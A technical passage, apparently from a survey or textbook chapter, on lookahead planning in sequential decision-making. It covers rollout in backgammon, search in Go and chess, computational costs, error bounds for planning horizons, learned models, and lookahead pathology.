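Setting the terminal coefficient too low can do much more harm than setting it too high. As the coefficient approaches zero, the cost grows without limit. If the coefficient is too high, the cost never exceeds $2x^2$, the cost of bringing the state to zero in one move, which is 24% above the optimum.

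Bertsekas concludes from this that a planner should calculate the first step precisely but can simplify the later ones. It is usually safe to replace random quantities with their averages only after the first step. In the selling problem, planning with the average for all three offers made the seller wrongly take the 60. If the seller keeps the next offer random and uses the average only for the last two, waiting is worth 65, so the seller waits.

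The rapid improvement depends on a reasonably good terminal value. If that value is too far off, Bertsekas recommends a longer lookahead or a more powerful form of estimate. When there are only a few possible decisions, as in the selling problem, the loss doesn't shrink smoothly, because an error causes no loss until it changes the decision. In two-player games, the curve in Bellman's equation may not bend the same way everywhere, which weakens the convergence argument.

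### Backgammon

In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro and Gregory Galperin tested rollout in backgammon. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, now available as Tesauro and Galperin (2025), describes the method. After each candidate move, the program played the game out to the end many times with random dice, with a base player moving for both sides. It then chose the move with the best average result.

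Good moves in backgammon often differ by only about 0.01 points, so the program needed 10,000 or more simulated games to tell two of them apart. It dropped candidates that were clearly worse than the best move or nearly equal to it, which cut the total to a few tens of thousands of games per move. The base player still had to make about a million decisions for each move, so the experiments ran on 16 to 32 processors of an IBM supercomputer.

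The opponent was TD-Gammon, Tesauro's strong neural-network program, playing without deeper search. One simple network, about as good as a weak intermediate player, lost to it by 0.52 points per game on its own and by 0.01 with rollout. A better simple network lost by 0.32 on its own but won by 0.04 with rollout.

Tesauro and Galperin also measured how many points each player gave up per decision in about 800 test positions:

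| Base player | Loss per decision, alone | Loss with rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Better simple network | 0.0291 | 0.0075 |
| TD-Gammon, rollout cut off after 7 steps | 0.0120 | 0.0018 |

Full simulations with TD-Gammon were too slow, so they were stopped after seven steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. The estimated loss for the best human players was 0.005 to 0.006 per decision. The TD-Gammon result may overstate its performance, because the same network had produced the reference values for the test positions.

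These results fit the idea that better base players gain proportionally more from rollout, but the effect is weaker than the squared errors above would suggest. Replacing random moves with the better simple network cuts the base loss by a factor of 11 and the loss after rollout by a factor of 17. If rollout squared the errors, the second factor would be nearly 130.

### Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. When the search reached a new position, the network estimated the probability of winning from there, so the program did not need to simulate the rest of the game. The network also identified promising moves for the search to try first.

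The search in turn supplied the training data. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues had the program play millions of games against itself, using search for every move. They trained the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the winner of each game, which made the next round of searches stronger. This is an approximate form of policy iteration.

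They then compared the finished network alone with the complete program, which had five seconds per move. The network was rated 3,055 and the complete program 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

Chess experiments can separate the effect of planning ahead from that of the value estimate. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included three versions each of two self-trained programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero.

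| Program | Network picks the move | Value network alone | Network with a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network of 270 million parameters on about 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish, the leading search-based engine, so that it could predict them. It reached a rating of 2,299 without search. The same network reached 2,895 against people in fast online games. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) warn in *Beyond Search-Imitation* against calling such networks "grandmaster" level, because ratings depend heavily on the group of opponents.

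Networks have improved since then. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one that rated 2,374 when it picked moves directly and 2,466 when it evaluated the position after every legal move, on a scale that sets the 2024 network at 2,299. Search is still necessary with the new design. In the full Leela engine, the design added more than 100 points, and versions of that engine beat Stockfish in several tournaments. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a separate rating list from April 2026, on which Stockfish stood at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444, both with search.

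Additional search helps less as the search gets longer. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one large network's rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 search steps per move, but the last tenfold increase in steps added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the large one, reached 2,873 with 100,000 steps, which is lower than the large network's rating with 10,000.

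Bertsekas argues that lookahead during play matters more than the training done beforehand, which plays "a secondary role". The large gains from adding search to the same network support this, but training can matter more when comparing different networks. In *CHSM8* (2026), ChessLFM gained about 310 rating points from its own search, using about 30 times as much thinking time. With search, its rating from games against Stockfish was about 100 points above those of two networks that used no search, but it lost narrowly to both when it played them directly.

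Miłosz and colleagues point out that a network trained to imitate a search may not be ideal for playing without one. The probabilities it learns are only a rough guide to the best single move, and its training games contain positions that a weaker player without search would rarely reach. When they trained such a network further by having it play itself without search, its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. Another version, trained only on puzzles, got better at them but lost about 260 rating points.

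Networks without search may also depend heavily on familiar positions. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the 270-million-parameter network drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

An extra planned step can improve even a chess engine that already searches ahead. Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*, used one engine to predict the opponent's reply to each legal move and another to evaluate the resulting position. The combined player beat the evaluating engine by wide margins when thinking time was short and by smaller margins when it was long. However, some of its advantage may have come from extra computing, since a position has about 30 legal moves and the combined player needed two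 engine calculations for each, or roughly 60 per turn.

### Planning with a learned model

Games have known rules, so the program's model of the next position is exact. A robot usually has to learn its model from data, so each step it plans reduces the error from the value estimate but adds some error from the model.

The system $x'=x+u$ shows the trade-off. Suppose the controller wrongly believes that the next state is $x+0.5u$ and uses a terminal coefficient of 1. If it plans one step, the policy's true cost coefficient is 1.813. With two steps the coefficient is 1.618, almost exactly optimal, because the errors in the model and the terminal coefficient happen to cancel. With three steps it rises to 1.647, and with longer plans it approaches 1.691. As the plan gets longer, the terminal value matters less and the policy depends more on the wrong model.

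*Improving RL with lookahead* (Sikchi, 2022) describes LOOP (Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning), a method Sikchi published the year before with Wenxuan Zhou and David Held. LOOP learns a model and a value function from recorded experience. To choose an action, it plans $H$ steps ahead in the learned model and adds the learned value of the final state.

To train the value function on the planner's own behaviour, the program would have to run the planner at every training step, which is slow. LOOP instead learns the value of a fast neural network that picks actions directly, the *actor*. But the planner, which collects the data, may behave differently from the actor, and this mismatch can make training unstable. LOOP therefore keeps the planner close to the actor. It gives each possible sequence of actions $\tau$ a probability

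$$p(\tau)\ \propto\ p_{\text{actor}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\eta}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the predicted total reward, including the terminal value. A small $\eta$ lets the plan's predictions dominate, and a large one keeps the planner close to the actor.

When the program can't collect new data, errors in the model are more dangerous because the program can't correct them. In this setting, LOOP trains several models and scores each action sequence by its average predicted reward minus a penalty for how much the models disagree.

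Sikchi and colleagues tested this version on recorded data from simulated walking and running robots, starting from value functions learned by two existing methods. Adding the planner improved the results by an average of 15.91% for one method and 29.49% for the other. In experiments where the program could collect new data, LOOP did better than the method that supplied its value function. It did about as well as MBPO, another method that learns a model, on movement tasks and clearly better on tasks that involved handling objects.

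A planner can also enforce limits when it chooses actions. In simulated navigation tasks with obstacles, a version of LOOP considered only plans for which every one of its models predicted safety violations below a threshold. It learned much faster than existing safety-focused methods and committed fewer violations.

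## What each method costs to compute

A planner that combines search with a value estimate, as AlphaGo Zero does, divides its computation between fitting the estimate beforehand and searching at each decision. The best division depends on how fast the computation for each grows with the size of the problem.

### Counting the steps

Suppose each step offers $A$ possible decisions, and each decision has $W$ possible outcomes. A full tree over $H$ steps then has $(A\times W)^H$ paths. With ten decisions, ten outcomes and five steps, that makes ten billion paths. A program that checks a million paths a second would need almost three hours, and a sixth step would raise this to more than eleven days. (The selling problem got by with 27 because refusing was the only way to continue.)

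Computing a table of values for $S$ states takes about $S\times A\times W$ operations per period. With a million states, the same five steps take 500 million operations, a twentieth of the tree's total, and the table covers every state instead of only the present one. Doubling the number of steps doubles the table's work but squares the number of paths in the tree. The tree's work doesn't depend on the number of states, so in this example the tree takes fewer operations for a single decision once there are more than 20 million states.

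Both counts apply when the program checks every possibility, which a linear program avoids. With ten options an hour, a battery has $10^{24}$ possible schedules for a day, but solving its linear program, which has about 150 unknowns, finds the best one without listing them.

### Sampling the tree

A planner can shrink the tree by sampling outcomes. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this can give near-optimal decisions however many states there are. Their algorithm needs only a simulator. From the current state, it tries every decision $C$ times, does the same from each state it reaches, and stops after $H$ steps. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples and choosing the best decision at each point. The running time grows like $(A\times C)^H$, which doesn't depend on the number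 of states $S$. With ten decisions and a million possible outcomes for each, a full three-step tree has $10^{21}$ paths, but sampling five outcomes per decision reduces this to 125,000.

Five samples out of a million give a very poor picture of what might happen next, but the planner only needs the average value of the next state, and a modest sample can estimate an average well. Errors also don't pile up without limit as the tree gets deeper. If sampling adds an error of at most $\lambda$ at each level, and the estimates one level further down are wrong by at most $\alpha_n$, then

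$$\alpha_{n+1}=\gamma(\lambda+\alpha_n)$$

because discounting shrinks both errors on the way up. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and values lie between 0 and 10. With $\lambda=0.05$, the error after 50 levels is at most about 0.5.

The idea behind the algorithm is much more practical than its guarantee. With two possible decisions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1, the formulas require 79 levels and about 55 billion samples per decision at each point, or roughly $10^{872}$ steps. Kearns and colleagues found that taking fewer samples at deeper levels reduces the running time to its square root, still $10^{436}$ steps here. They also suggest merging repeated states and using value estimates at the ends of branches.

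No algorithm can avoid exponential growth in every problem. Kearns and colleagues proved this using a tree of depth $H$ with two decisions at each point and a reward at one randomly chosen end point. A planner with no information beyond the simulator's output needs on the order of $2^H$ calls to find the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted loss of 0.01, that is about 14 trillion calls. A table would do no better, since the problem has about as many states as the tree has branch points. A planner can avoid this search only with further information, such as a value estimate that points towards the reward.

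### When tree search goes wrong

Monte Carlo tree search finds the best decision given unlimited time, but this guarantee doesn't bound the time it needs. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007), Coquelin and Munos studied the worst case for the usual selection rule, which adds a logarithmic bonus to the average reward.

The trap works like a ten-step corridor with a side door at every step. Leaving by the first door gives a reward of 0.9, the second gives 0.8, and so on down to 0 for the last, but walking to the end gives 1. A program that tried each path once would find the best one in eleven simulations. In tree search, the first simulations that go further earn less than 0.9, so the search mostly takes the first door and returns to the corridor only as its exploration bonus slowly grows. The few simulations that go further meet the same problem at the second door, and again at the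 third.

The time before the search first reaches the end grows like a tower of exponentials, with nearly one level for each step of the corridor. A tower of four levels, $e^{e^{e^e}}$, has more than 1.6 million digits. This happens because the bonus formula assumes that repeated trials of a decision are independent draws from one distribution, but the results change as the search improves deeper in the tree.

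*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) extends this kind of result to the search in AlphaGo and its successors. Go and chess programs still play well, probably because a position that turns out to be good after many moves usually shows early signs of this that a trained network can detect.

### Many stages or many variables

Planners who build scenario trees by sampling face similar growth. For a two-stage plan, the number of scenarios needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many. With more stages, the planner has to sample afresh at every branch point, and a hundred samples at each gives 100 million scenarios for a five-stage plan. *Complexity of Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming* (2019) credits Arkadi Nemirovski and Alexander Shapiro with showing that the number of scenarios has to rise exponentially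 with the number of stages. In *On complexity of stochastic programming problems*, Nemirovski and Shapiro called multistage problems "in general, intractable".

In *Numerical Methods for Convex Multistage Stochastic Optimization*, Lan and Shapiro describe cutting planes as suited to problems with many stages but few state variables. Stochastic approximation, which improves the decisions a little after each random sample, suits problems with few stages and many variables.

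Their analysis includes a variant of SDDP called explorative dual dynamic programming. Its forward pass works out where every sampled outcome would lead and moves to the state furthest from those it has already estimated well. The number of passes it needs is at most about

$$(T-1)\Big(\frac{D}{\varepsilon}+1\Big)^{n}$$

where $T$ is the number of stages, $n$ the number of state variables, $D$ the width of the range they cover and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. With twelve stages and a tolerance of a tenth of the range, the limit is 121 passes for one reservoir and about 285 billion for ten. The earliest limit for ordinary SDDP, which picks its path at random, multiplied this by $N^{T-2}$ for $N$ outcomes per stage, a factor of ten billion for ten outcomes. Leclère's proof has since removed this exponential growth.

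A repeating pattern can also cut the number of stages. Lan and Shapiro mention a hydropower study that planned five years of monthly decisions and added another five years so that the end of the plan would not distort them, for 120 stages in total. Since the inflow pattern repeats every year, twelve value functions are enough, one for each calendar month, with January following December. The first-stage value is almost the same as with 120 stages.

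### The break-even point

Suppose a value estimate takes ten hours to fit and then 0.01 seconds per decision, while planning takes 2 seconds per decision and no preparation. The estimate saves 1.99 seconds each time, so it pays for itself after

$$\frac{36{,}000}{2-0.01}\approx 18{,}100\ \text{decisions.}$$

A single battery that makes one decision an hour takes just over two years to reach that number of decisions. A taxi dispatcher who makes one every ten seconds takes about two days, as would 360 similar batteries that can share one estimate.

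If conditions shift and the owner has to refit the estimate every month, the battery makes only about 720 decisions between refits. Planning all of them takes 24 minutes, while the fit takes ten hours. The estimate saves time only if the battery makes at least 18,100 decisions between refits. Starting from the old estimate may shorten the refit. If the refit takes half an hour, the estimate starts to save time after about 900 decisions, or 38 days for the hourly battery.

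The deadline for each decision and the computing time needed for simulation can matter more than the total computing time. If a bid is due within a second, a two-second plan is useless even if the owner rarely needs one, whereas a value estimate can be fitted overnight. Tuning or testing a planning policy requires running the planner at every simulated decision. Simulating a thousand days with 24 decisions each takes more than 13 hours with a planner that needs 2 seconds per decision, and four minutes with a value estimate that needs 0.01 seconds. On these figures, the planner uses more computing than the estimate before either has made a real decision.

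### Training against search

The same choice arises for game programs, which can use computing for a better network or a longer search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between the two in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions of them during training.

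On the largest board, Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. Ten times as much training made up for searching about 15 times fewer positions, down to a single position. Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training for the same gain in strength, because search deals only with the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

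At this ratio, a program that has trained for ten hours and searches for 2 seconds a move could instead train for a hundred hours and search for 0.13 seconds a move. The time saved on search makes up for the extra 90 hours of training after about 174,000 moves.

It also implies a rule for the best division. At a fixed playing strength, the search per move $s$ is proportional to $B^{-1.18}$, where $B$ is the training compute, because the base-ten logarithm of 15 is 1.18. Over $M$ moves, the total $B+Ms$ is smallest when

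$$B=1.18\,Ms$$

so training should take slightly more than half of all the computing the program will ever do. If the program is going to play ten times as many moves, it should train about 2.9 times as much and search about 3.5 times less.

These figures hold only where the ratio does, and Jones measured it on a small game with short searches. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found that strength grew similarly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but that result covers only training. In the chess experiments described earlier, even ten times as much search didn't make up for a smaller network.

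In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, raising the search from 200 to 1,600 positions per move lifted one network's average score against a fixed opponent from 0.318 to 0.748. But during self-play training, longer searches also mean fewer finished games to learn from. After trying several ways to vary the search from move to move, the developers kept a single limit for all recorded moves and raised it in stages.

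A larger network takes longer to evaluate each position. *PureTD* (2026), which trains backgammon networks to play without search, recommends choosing a complete program's network size and search depth together, within a fixed time per move.

Developers of language models face the same trade-off when a model can make several attempts at a question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that training helps with every future question while extra attempts help with only one, so training is the better use of compute for a model that will answer billions of questions. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) puts training and attempts into one compute budget. Larger models need more compute per attempt, and the best choice under this budget is to train a model on far more data for its size than the usual formulas recommend.

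### Seeing outcomes before acting

All the planners so far have access to, at most, the probabilities of different outcomes. A separate line of research studies *transition look-ahead*, where an agent sees, before each decision, which states it would actually reach under every possible sequence of its next $\ell$ decisions. A navigation app with reliable reports from drivers further along the road comes close to this.

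Merlis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching*, stresses that lookahead information differs from planning ahead with a model. Planning only computes a good decision from what the agent already knows, while lookahead information raises the amount that even a perfect planner can earn. If the seller with an offer of 60 could see each next offer before answering the current one, the average result would rise from 73.75 to 76.875.

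Using the information well is a computing problem of its own, because what the agent sees becomes part of the state. With ten decisions that can each lead to 100 states, there are $10^{20}$ possible views just one step ahead. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, showed that one step is nevertheless manageable. Suppose decision 1 leads to a state worth 100 with probability one quarter and otherwise to one worth 20, and decision 2 leads to a state worth 60 or 0 with equal probability. The agent will take the best state on view, so it is enough to sort the four states by value and find the probability that each is the best available:

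$$\tfrac14\cdot100+\tfrac38\cdot60+\tfrac38\cdot20=55$$

Without look-ahead, the better decision is worth 40. The sorted list has only 1,000 entries in the larger example. A linear program with one value for each original state finds the optimal policy by checking such lists. It does this in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

The problem becomes NP-hard with two or more steps of lookahead. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known ones. Pla and colleagues proved this with a game in which the agent can wait or commit. Each time it waits, it sees a new random set of $k$ options. Once it commits, it sees each option's payoff and takes the best. To know when to stop waiting, the agent has to know how good the best possible set is, and finding the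 $k$ random payoffs with the highest expected maximum is itself NP-hard.

The difficulty comes from acting optimally forever on a stream of overlapping previews, and it concerns exact solutions in the worst case. Planning two steps ahead with a model needn't be hard, because a two-step tree has only $(A\times W)^2$ paths.

The first proof needed a discount factor very close to 1, so that waiting barely reduced the value of later rewards. A second paper, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026), removed this condition by giving the agent a small reward for waiting that exactly offsets the discounting. It also presented an approximate method that runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of lookahead steps. The method samples $N$ possible outcomes for one period and computes in advance a value for every combination of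 a state and $\ell$ sampled periods. To make each decision, it plans through the real preview and uses the stored values where the preview ends.

The method stores $S\times N^{\ell}$ values, so its memory use still grows exponentially with $\ell$. Pla and colleagues tested it with $N=8$ samples on a wind farm with a battery, modelled with 2,100 states, where three steps of look-ahead require about 1.1 million stored values. It clearly outperformed controllers that commit to a whole block of decisions, and one that replans every step but ignores what happens after the forecast ends. The method's guarantee would require billions of samples here, so only the test supports using eight.

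An agent that has to learn the probabilities as it goes can recompute the stored values only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on decisions, which means recomputing them 15 times over 18,100 decisions. This schedule suits conditions that stay the same while the agent learns, but it would react too slowly if they changed.

Other researchers have made the problem easier by limiting how the agent uses its previews. The simplest way is to use them in blocks of fixed length, but Merlis shows that this can lose almost all of the reward. For example, an agent might face one forced move followed by six steps with ten choices each, where each of the million end points gives a reward of 1 with probability one in a million. If the agent looks six steps ahead after the forced move, it finds a reward about 63% of the time. If its six-step block starts at the forced move instead, it can't see the rewards until only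 ten end points are left. No fixed block length earns more than 0.01 on average.

Merlis's remedy lets the length of each block depend on the state, which here gives a block of one step and then a block of six. Dynamic programming can find the best such policy efficiently. Replanning at every step doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the usual controllers value each end point by its own expected reward and miss the advantage of choosing among a million end points once the rewards are visible.

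*Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the blocks fixed but lets the agent react to the states it reaches inside each one, which matters when the predictions are imperfect. The method stores only one value per state, and planning a block of $K$ steps takes about $K\times S^2\times A$ operations. For the wind farm, with nine possible decisions, a 24-step block takes just under a billion operations. If a new prediction arrived every period and each of its steps could take 100 forms, an exact table would need $2.1\times10^{51}$ entries.

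## How many steps ahead to plan

Each extra step of planning takes more computation, and in a full tree it multiplies the work. The benefit depends on two kinds of error. A longer plan reduces the effect of errors in the terminal value, but it lets errors in the lookahead model accumulate over more steps.

### A limit on the loss

Suppose that the lookahead model is correct and that the terminal value of every state is within $e$ of its true value. The planner plans $H$ steps, carries out the first decision and plans again. Compared with the best policy, this one loses at most

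$$\frac{2\gamma^{H}e}{1-\gamma}$$

in expected total discounted reward.

The proof starts with what one planned step does to an error. The planner works out a state's value from the values of the states that may follow it. Discounting multiplies their errors by $\gamma$, and neither averaging nor choosing the best option can make the largest error any larger. Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

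$$\lVert TJ-J^{*}\rVert_{\infty}\le\gamma\,\lVert J-J^{*}\rVert_{\infty}$$

where $J$ is an estimate, $J^{*}$ the true value function, $TJ$ the estimate after one planned step, and the double bars give the largest error in any state. After $H$ steps, the score of each current option is therefore off by at most $\gamma^{H}e$. In the worst case, the best option scores that much too low and another option scores that much too high, so the planner picks an option that is worse by $2\gamma^{H}e$. The same mistake can happen at every later decision, and $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

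With $\gamma=0.9$ and $e=1$, the limit is 18 when planning one step ahead, 11.8 for five steps and 2.4 for twenty. Planning about seven more steps halves the limit. With $\gamma=0.99$, halving it takes about 69 more steps.

Planning with no terminal value is the same as estimating every terminal value as zero, which usually makes $e$ large. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the true values lie between 0 and 10. Adding 5 to every estimate would change no decision and would put each one within 5 of the true value, so we can take $e=5$. The limit on the loss is then 59 for five steps and 12.2 for twenty, although the loss can never exceed 10. It takes 22 steps to bring the limit below 10 and 44 to bring it below 1.

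### Why real losses are usually smaller

When rewards are never negative, a tighter limit on the planner's loss applies to plans without a terminal value. Under the condition used earlier for rollout, the planner earns on average at least the total of the $H$-step plan. Everything after the plan is worth at most $10\gamma^H$, so the planner can lose at most that much. This limit is 5.9 for five steps and 1.2 for twenty, a tenth of the general limit.

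The general limit also assumes that errors always favour the wrong option, but an error that is the same for every option does no harm. The selling problem has no discounting, so by the argument above an extra planned step should not help, yet one step cut an error from 15 to 8.75.

The loss itself doesn't always fall as $H$ grows, even when the limit on it does. In *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, Bertsekas (2019) asks students whether longer lookahead always produces a better policy. It doesn't, even with a correct model. In the selling problem, planning one offer ahead and then using an estimate of 35 made the seller wrongly take the 60. Directly using an estimate of 70 for all three offers would have led to the right decision. Planning ahead fails here because it happens to reach a worse estimate.

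The structure of the problem also limits the loss from planning only a few steps ahead. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari give bounds on this loss for accurate models, some based only on the rewards and others only on the transitions between states. If every decision leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, a policy that considers only the immediate reward is optimal.

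When a planner has a useful estimate of the value of its plan's final state, the gains from planning further ahead often run out early. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that takes over when a learned controller is about to act unsafely, and adds a learned value for the state where its plan ends. On a simulated course with gates, planning five steps ahead worked much better than planning one, but planning nine worked no better than five.

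### Errors in the model

Now suppose the model is wrong too. Let $m$ be the most by which one planned step with this model misjudges a state, even when the values of the following states are correct. Each planned step then shrinks the existing error by $\gamma$ and adds up to $m$, so the score of each current option is off by at most

$$\gamma^{H}e+m\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{H-1})$$

Planning one more step changes this total by $\gamma^{H}\big(m-(1-\gamma)e\big)$. The extra step helps if the model's error per step, $m$, is smaller than $(1-\gamma)e$ and hurts if it is larger. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $e=1$, the threshold is $m=0.1$.

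If the model's error is the same at every step, the best length under this rule is either the shortest or the longest. Forecasts usually get worse with distance, so the best length is usually in between. For example, if the error is 0.02 at the first step, 0.04 at the second and so on, the first four steps help, the fifth makes no difference and every later one hurts. This rule compares worst cases, so the actual best length may differ.

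Discounting keeps the total from model errors to at most $m/(1-\gamma)$, much as it bounds the errors from sampling a tree. Lu and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that receive predictions $K$ steps ahead. The loss from the predictions' limited range shrinks like $\gamma^K$, and the loss from prediction errors is at most proportional to the error divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$, however large $K$ is. They also show that neither rate can be improved in the worst case.

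The best planning horizon can be quite short in practice. *HaM-World* (2026) tests a planner that uses a learned model of simulated movement tasks. When the trained model was frozen and only the planning horizon changed, longer plans were not consistently better, and the useful range was roughly 3 to 12 steps.

### Models learned from little data

A planner searches for whatever looks best in its model, so when the model is estimated from data, the planner tends to find errors that happen to make a plan look good. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) compares this with overfitting, where a flexible formula fits the noise in its data, and treats the length of the plan as a measure of flexibility.

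Lowering the discount factor shortens the plan. A planner that uses $\gamma$ looks ahead effectively $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 steps for 0.99 and 10 for 0.9. The resulting policy is still evaluated with the true discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. When the rewards are known, $\gamma$ also limits which policies could be optimal under some transition probabilities. If $\gamma=0$ and no two decisions tie for the highest immediate reward, there is only one such policy, regardless of the data. The set grows as $\gamma$ rises. With ten states and two decisions, it eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

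Suppose the planner has $n$ samples of what follows each decision in each state, and rewards are between 0 and $R_{\max}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and decisions and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the cost of looking less far ahead than the problem requires, and it falls as $\gamma$ rises. The second is the cost of trusting an estimated model, and it rises with $\gamma$ but falls with more data. The best $\gamma$ therefore tends to increase with the amount of data.

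The formula explains this trade-off much better than it predicts losses. With ten states, two decisions, $\gamma=\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$, the limit falls below 100, the largest possible total reward, only after about 270,000 samples for each decision in each state.

In experiments, the effect also matters with realistic amounts of data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size with a true discount factor of 0.99, and estimated models from 5 to 50 runs of ten random decisions. The loss fell and then rose as $\gamma$ increased. The best $\gamma$ increased with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of less than three steps. The true discount factor gives a horizon of about a hundred steps.

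They found the same pattern in Monte Carlo tree search, where the simulator is exact but the search samples only some of the possible futures. In a task where a simulated rover collects rocks, a medium search depth worked best at 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations per decision, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

### Forecasts that get worse with distance

De-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, measured how forecast errors affect battery trading. They generated two weeks of artificial prices with the statistical patterns of Estonian markets, added errors that grew the further ahead the forecast went, and replanned every three hours. The table shows the planning horizon, in hours, that earned the most on prices resembling those in the day-ahead market.

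| Time to fill the battery | Almost perfect forecasts | Errors typical of day-ahead forecasts | Ten times those errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 hours | 26 | 19 | 5 |
| 24 hours | 28 | 15 | 6 |

Batteries that charge and discharge slowly benefit from planning many steps ahead when forecasts are good, but bad forecasts remove most of that benefit. The largest forecast errors are about as large as those in a balancing market, where grid operators buy power at short notice.

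With errors typical of day-ahead forecasts, fast batteries usually lost little or no revenue when they planned too far ahead. With errors three times as large, two examples lost 4.2% and 6.3% of their revenue. The loss can be much larger when prices vary little, because a small forecast error can then reverse which of two hours looks cheaper. In one such case, a four-hour battery lost 30% even with day-ahead errors. All these plans gave leftover energy no value, so the results don't show how long a plan should be when it has a good terminal value.

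### Games in which deeper search plays worse

Nau (1983) described a large class of artificial games in which searching deeper consistently led to worse choices. Researchers call this *lookahead pathology*. They had assumed for decades that a game program would choose better moves if it searched deeper.

For example, suppose each position has two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A lost position leads only to positions that are won for the opponent, and a won position has exactly one winning move. The program judges positions at the end of its search as won or lost and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. It then works backwards, calling a position won if any move seems to leave the opponent in a lost one.

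A lost position looks won if the program misjudges either of the two positions after it, which happens $1-0.9^2=19\%$ of the time. A won position looks lost 9% of the time. Two levels above the judged positions, both errors are about 17%, and four levels above they are about 26% and 27%. A program that judges the positions directly after its own moves picks the winning move 90% of the time. Searching two levels deeper lowers this to 83%, and searching four levels deeper lowers it to 73%.

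The limit on the loss doesn't rule this out. Without discounting, planning never shrinks the largest error, and the limit doesn't depend on how many positions have wrong value estimates.

More moves per position make the problem worse. With ten moves, a lost position looks won 65% of the time after one level of search. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) compared earlier explanations and found three main conditions for the effect, as summarised in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022): many moves per position, neighbouring positions that are largely unrelated, and an evaluation with only a few possible values. *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) explains the last condition. Each level of search discards the extreme values, so an evaluation that starts with few values soon has only two left.

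Real games mostly lack the second condition. A chess player who is a queen ahead will still be ahead after most moves, so neighbouring positions have similar values. When Luštrek built this kind of dependence into the artificial games, the effect disappeared. Real games can also end early. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran the same program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made the program play worse when it could recognise wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it could recognise them at various levels.

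There are exceptions. Nau and colleagues found the effect in certain parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. It also occurs without an opponent. According to *Thinking Too Much*, it is a practical problem in pathfinding, where a program searches part of a map before each move and estimates the remaining distance. Researchers disagree about what prevents it there. In Luštrek's small artificial trees, estimates that never exceeded the true distance prevented it, while Sadikov and Bratko found that overestimates prevented it in the eight-puzzle, a sliding-tile game.

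### When more data cannot change the decision

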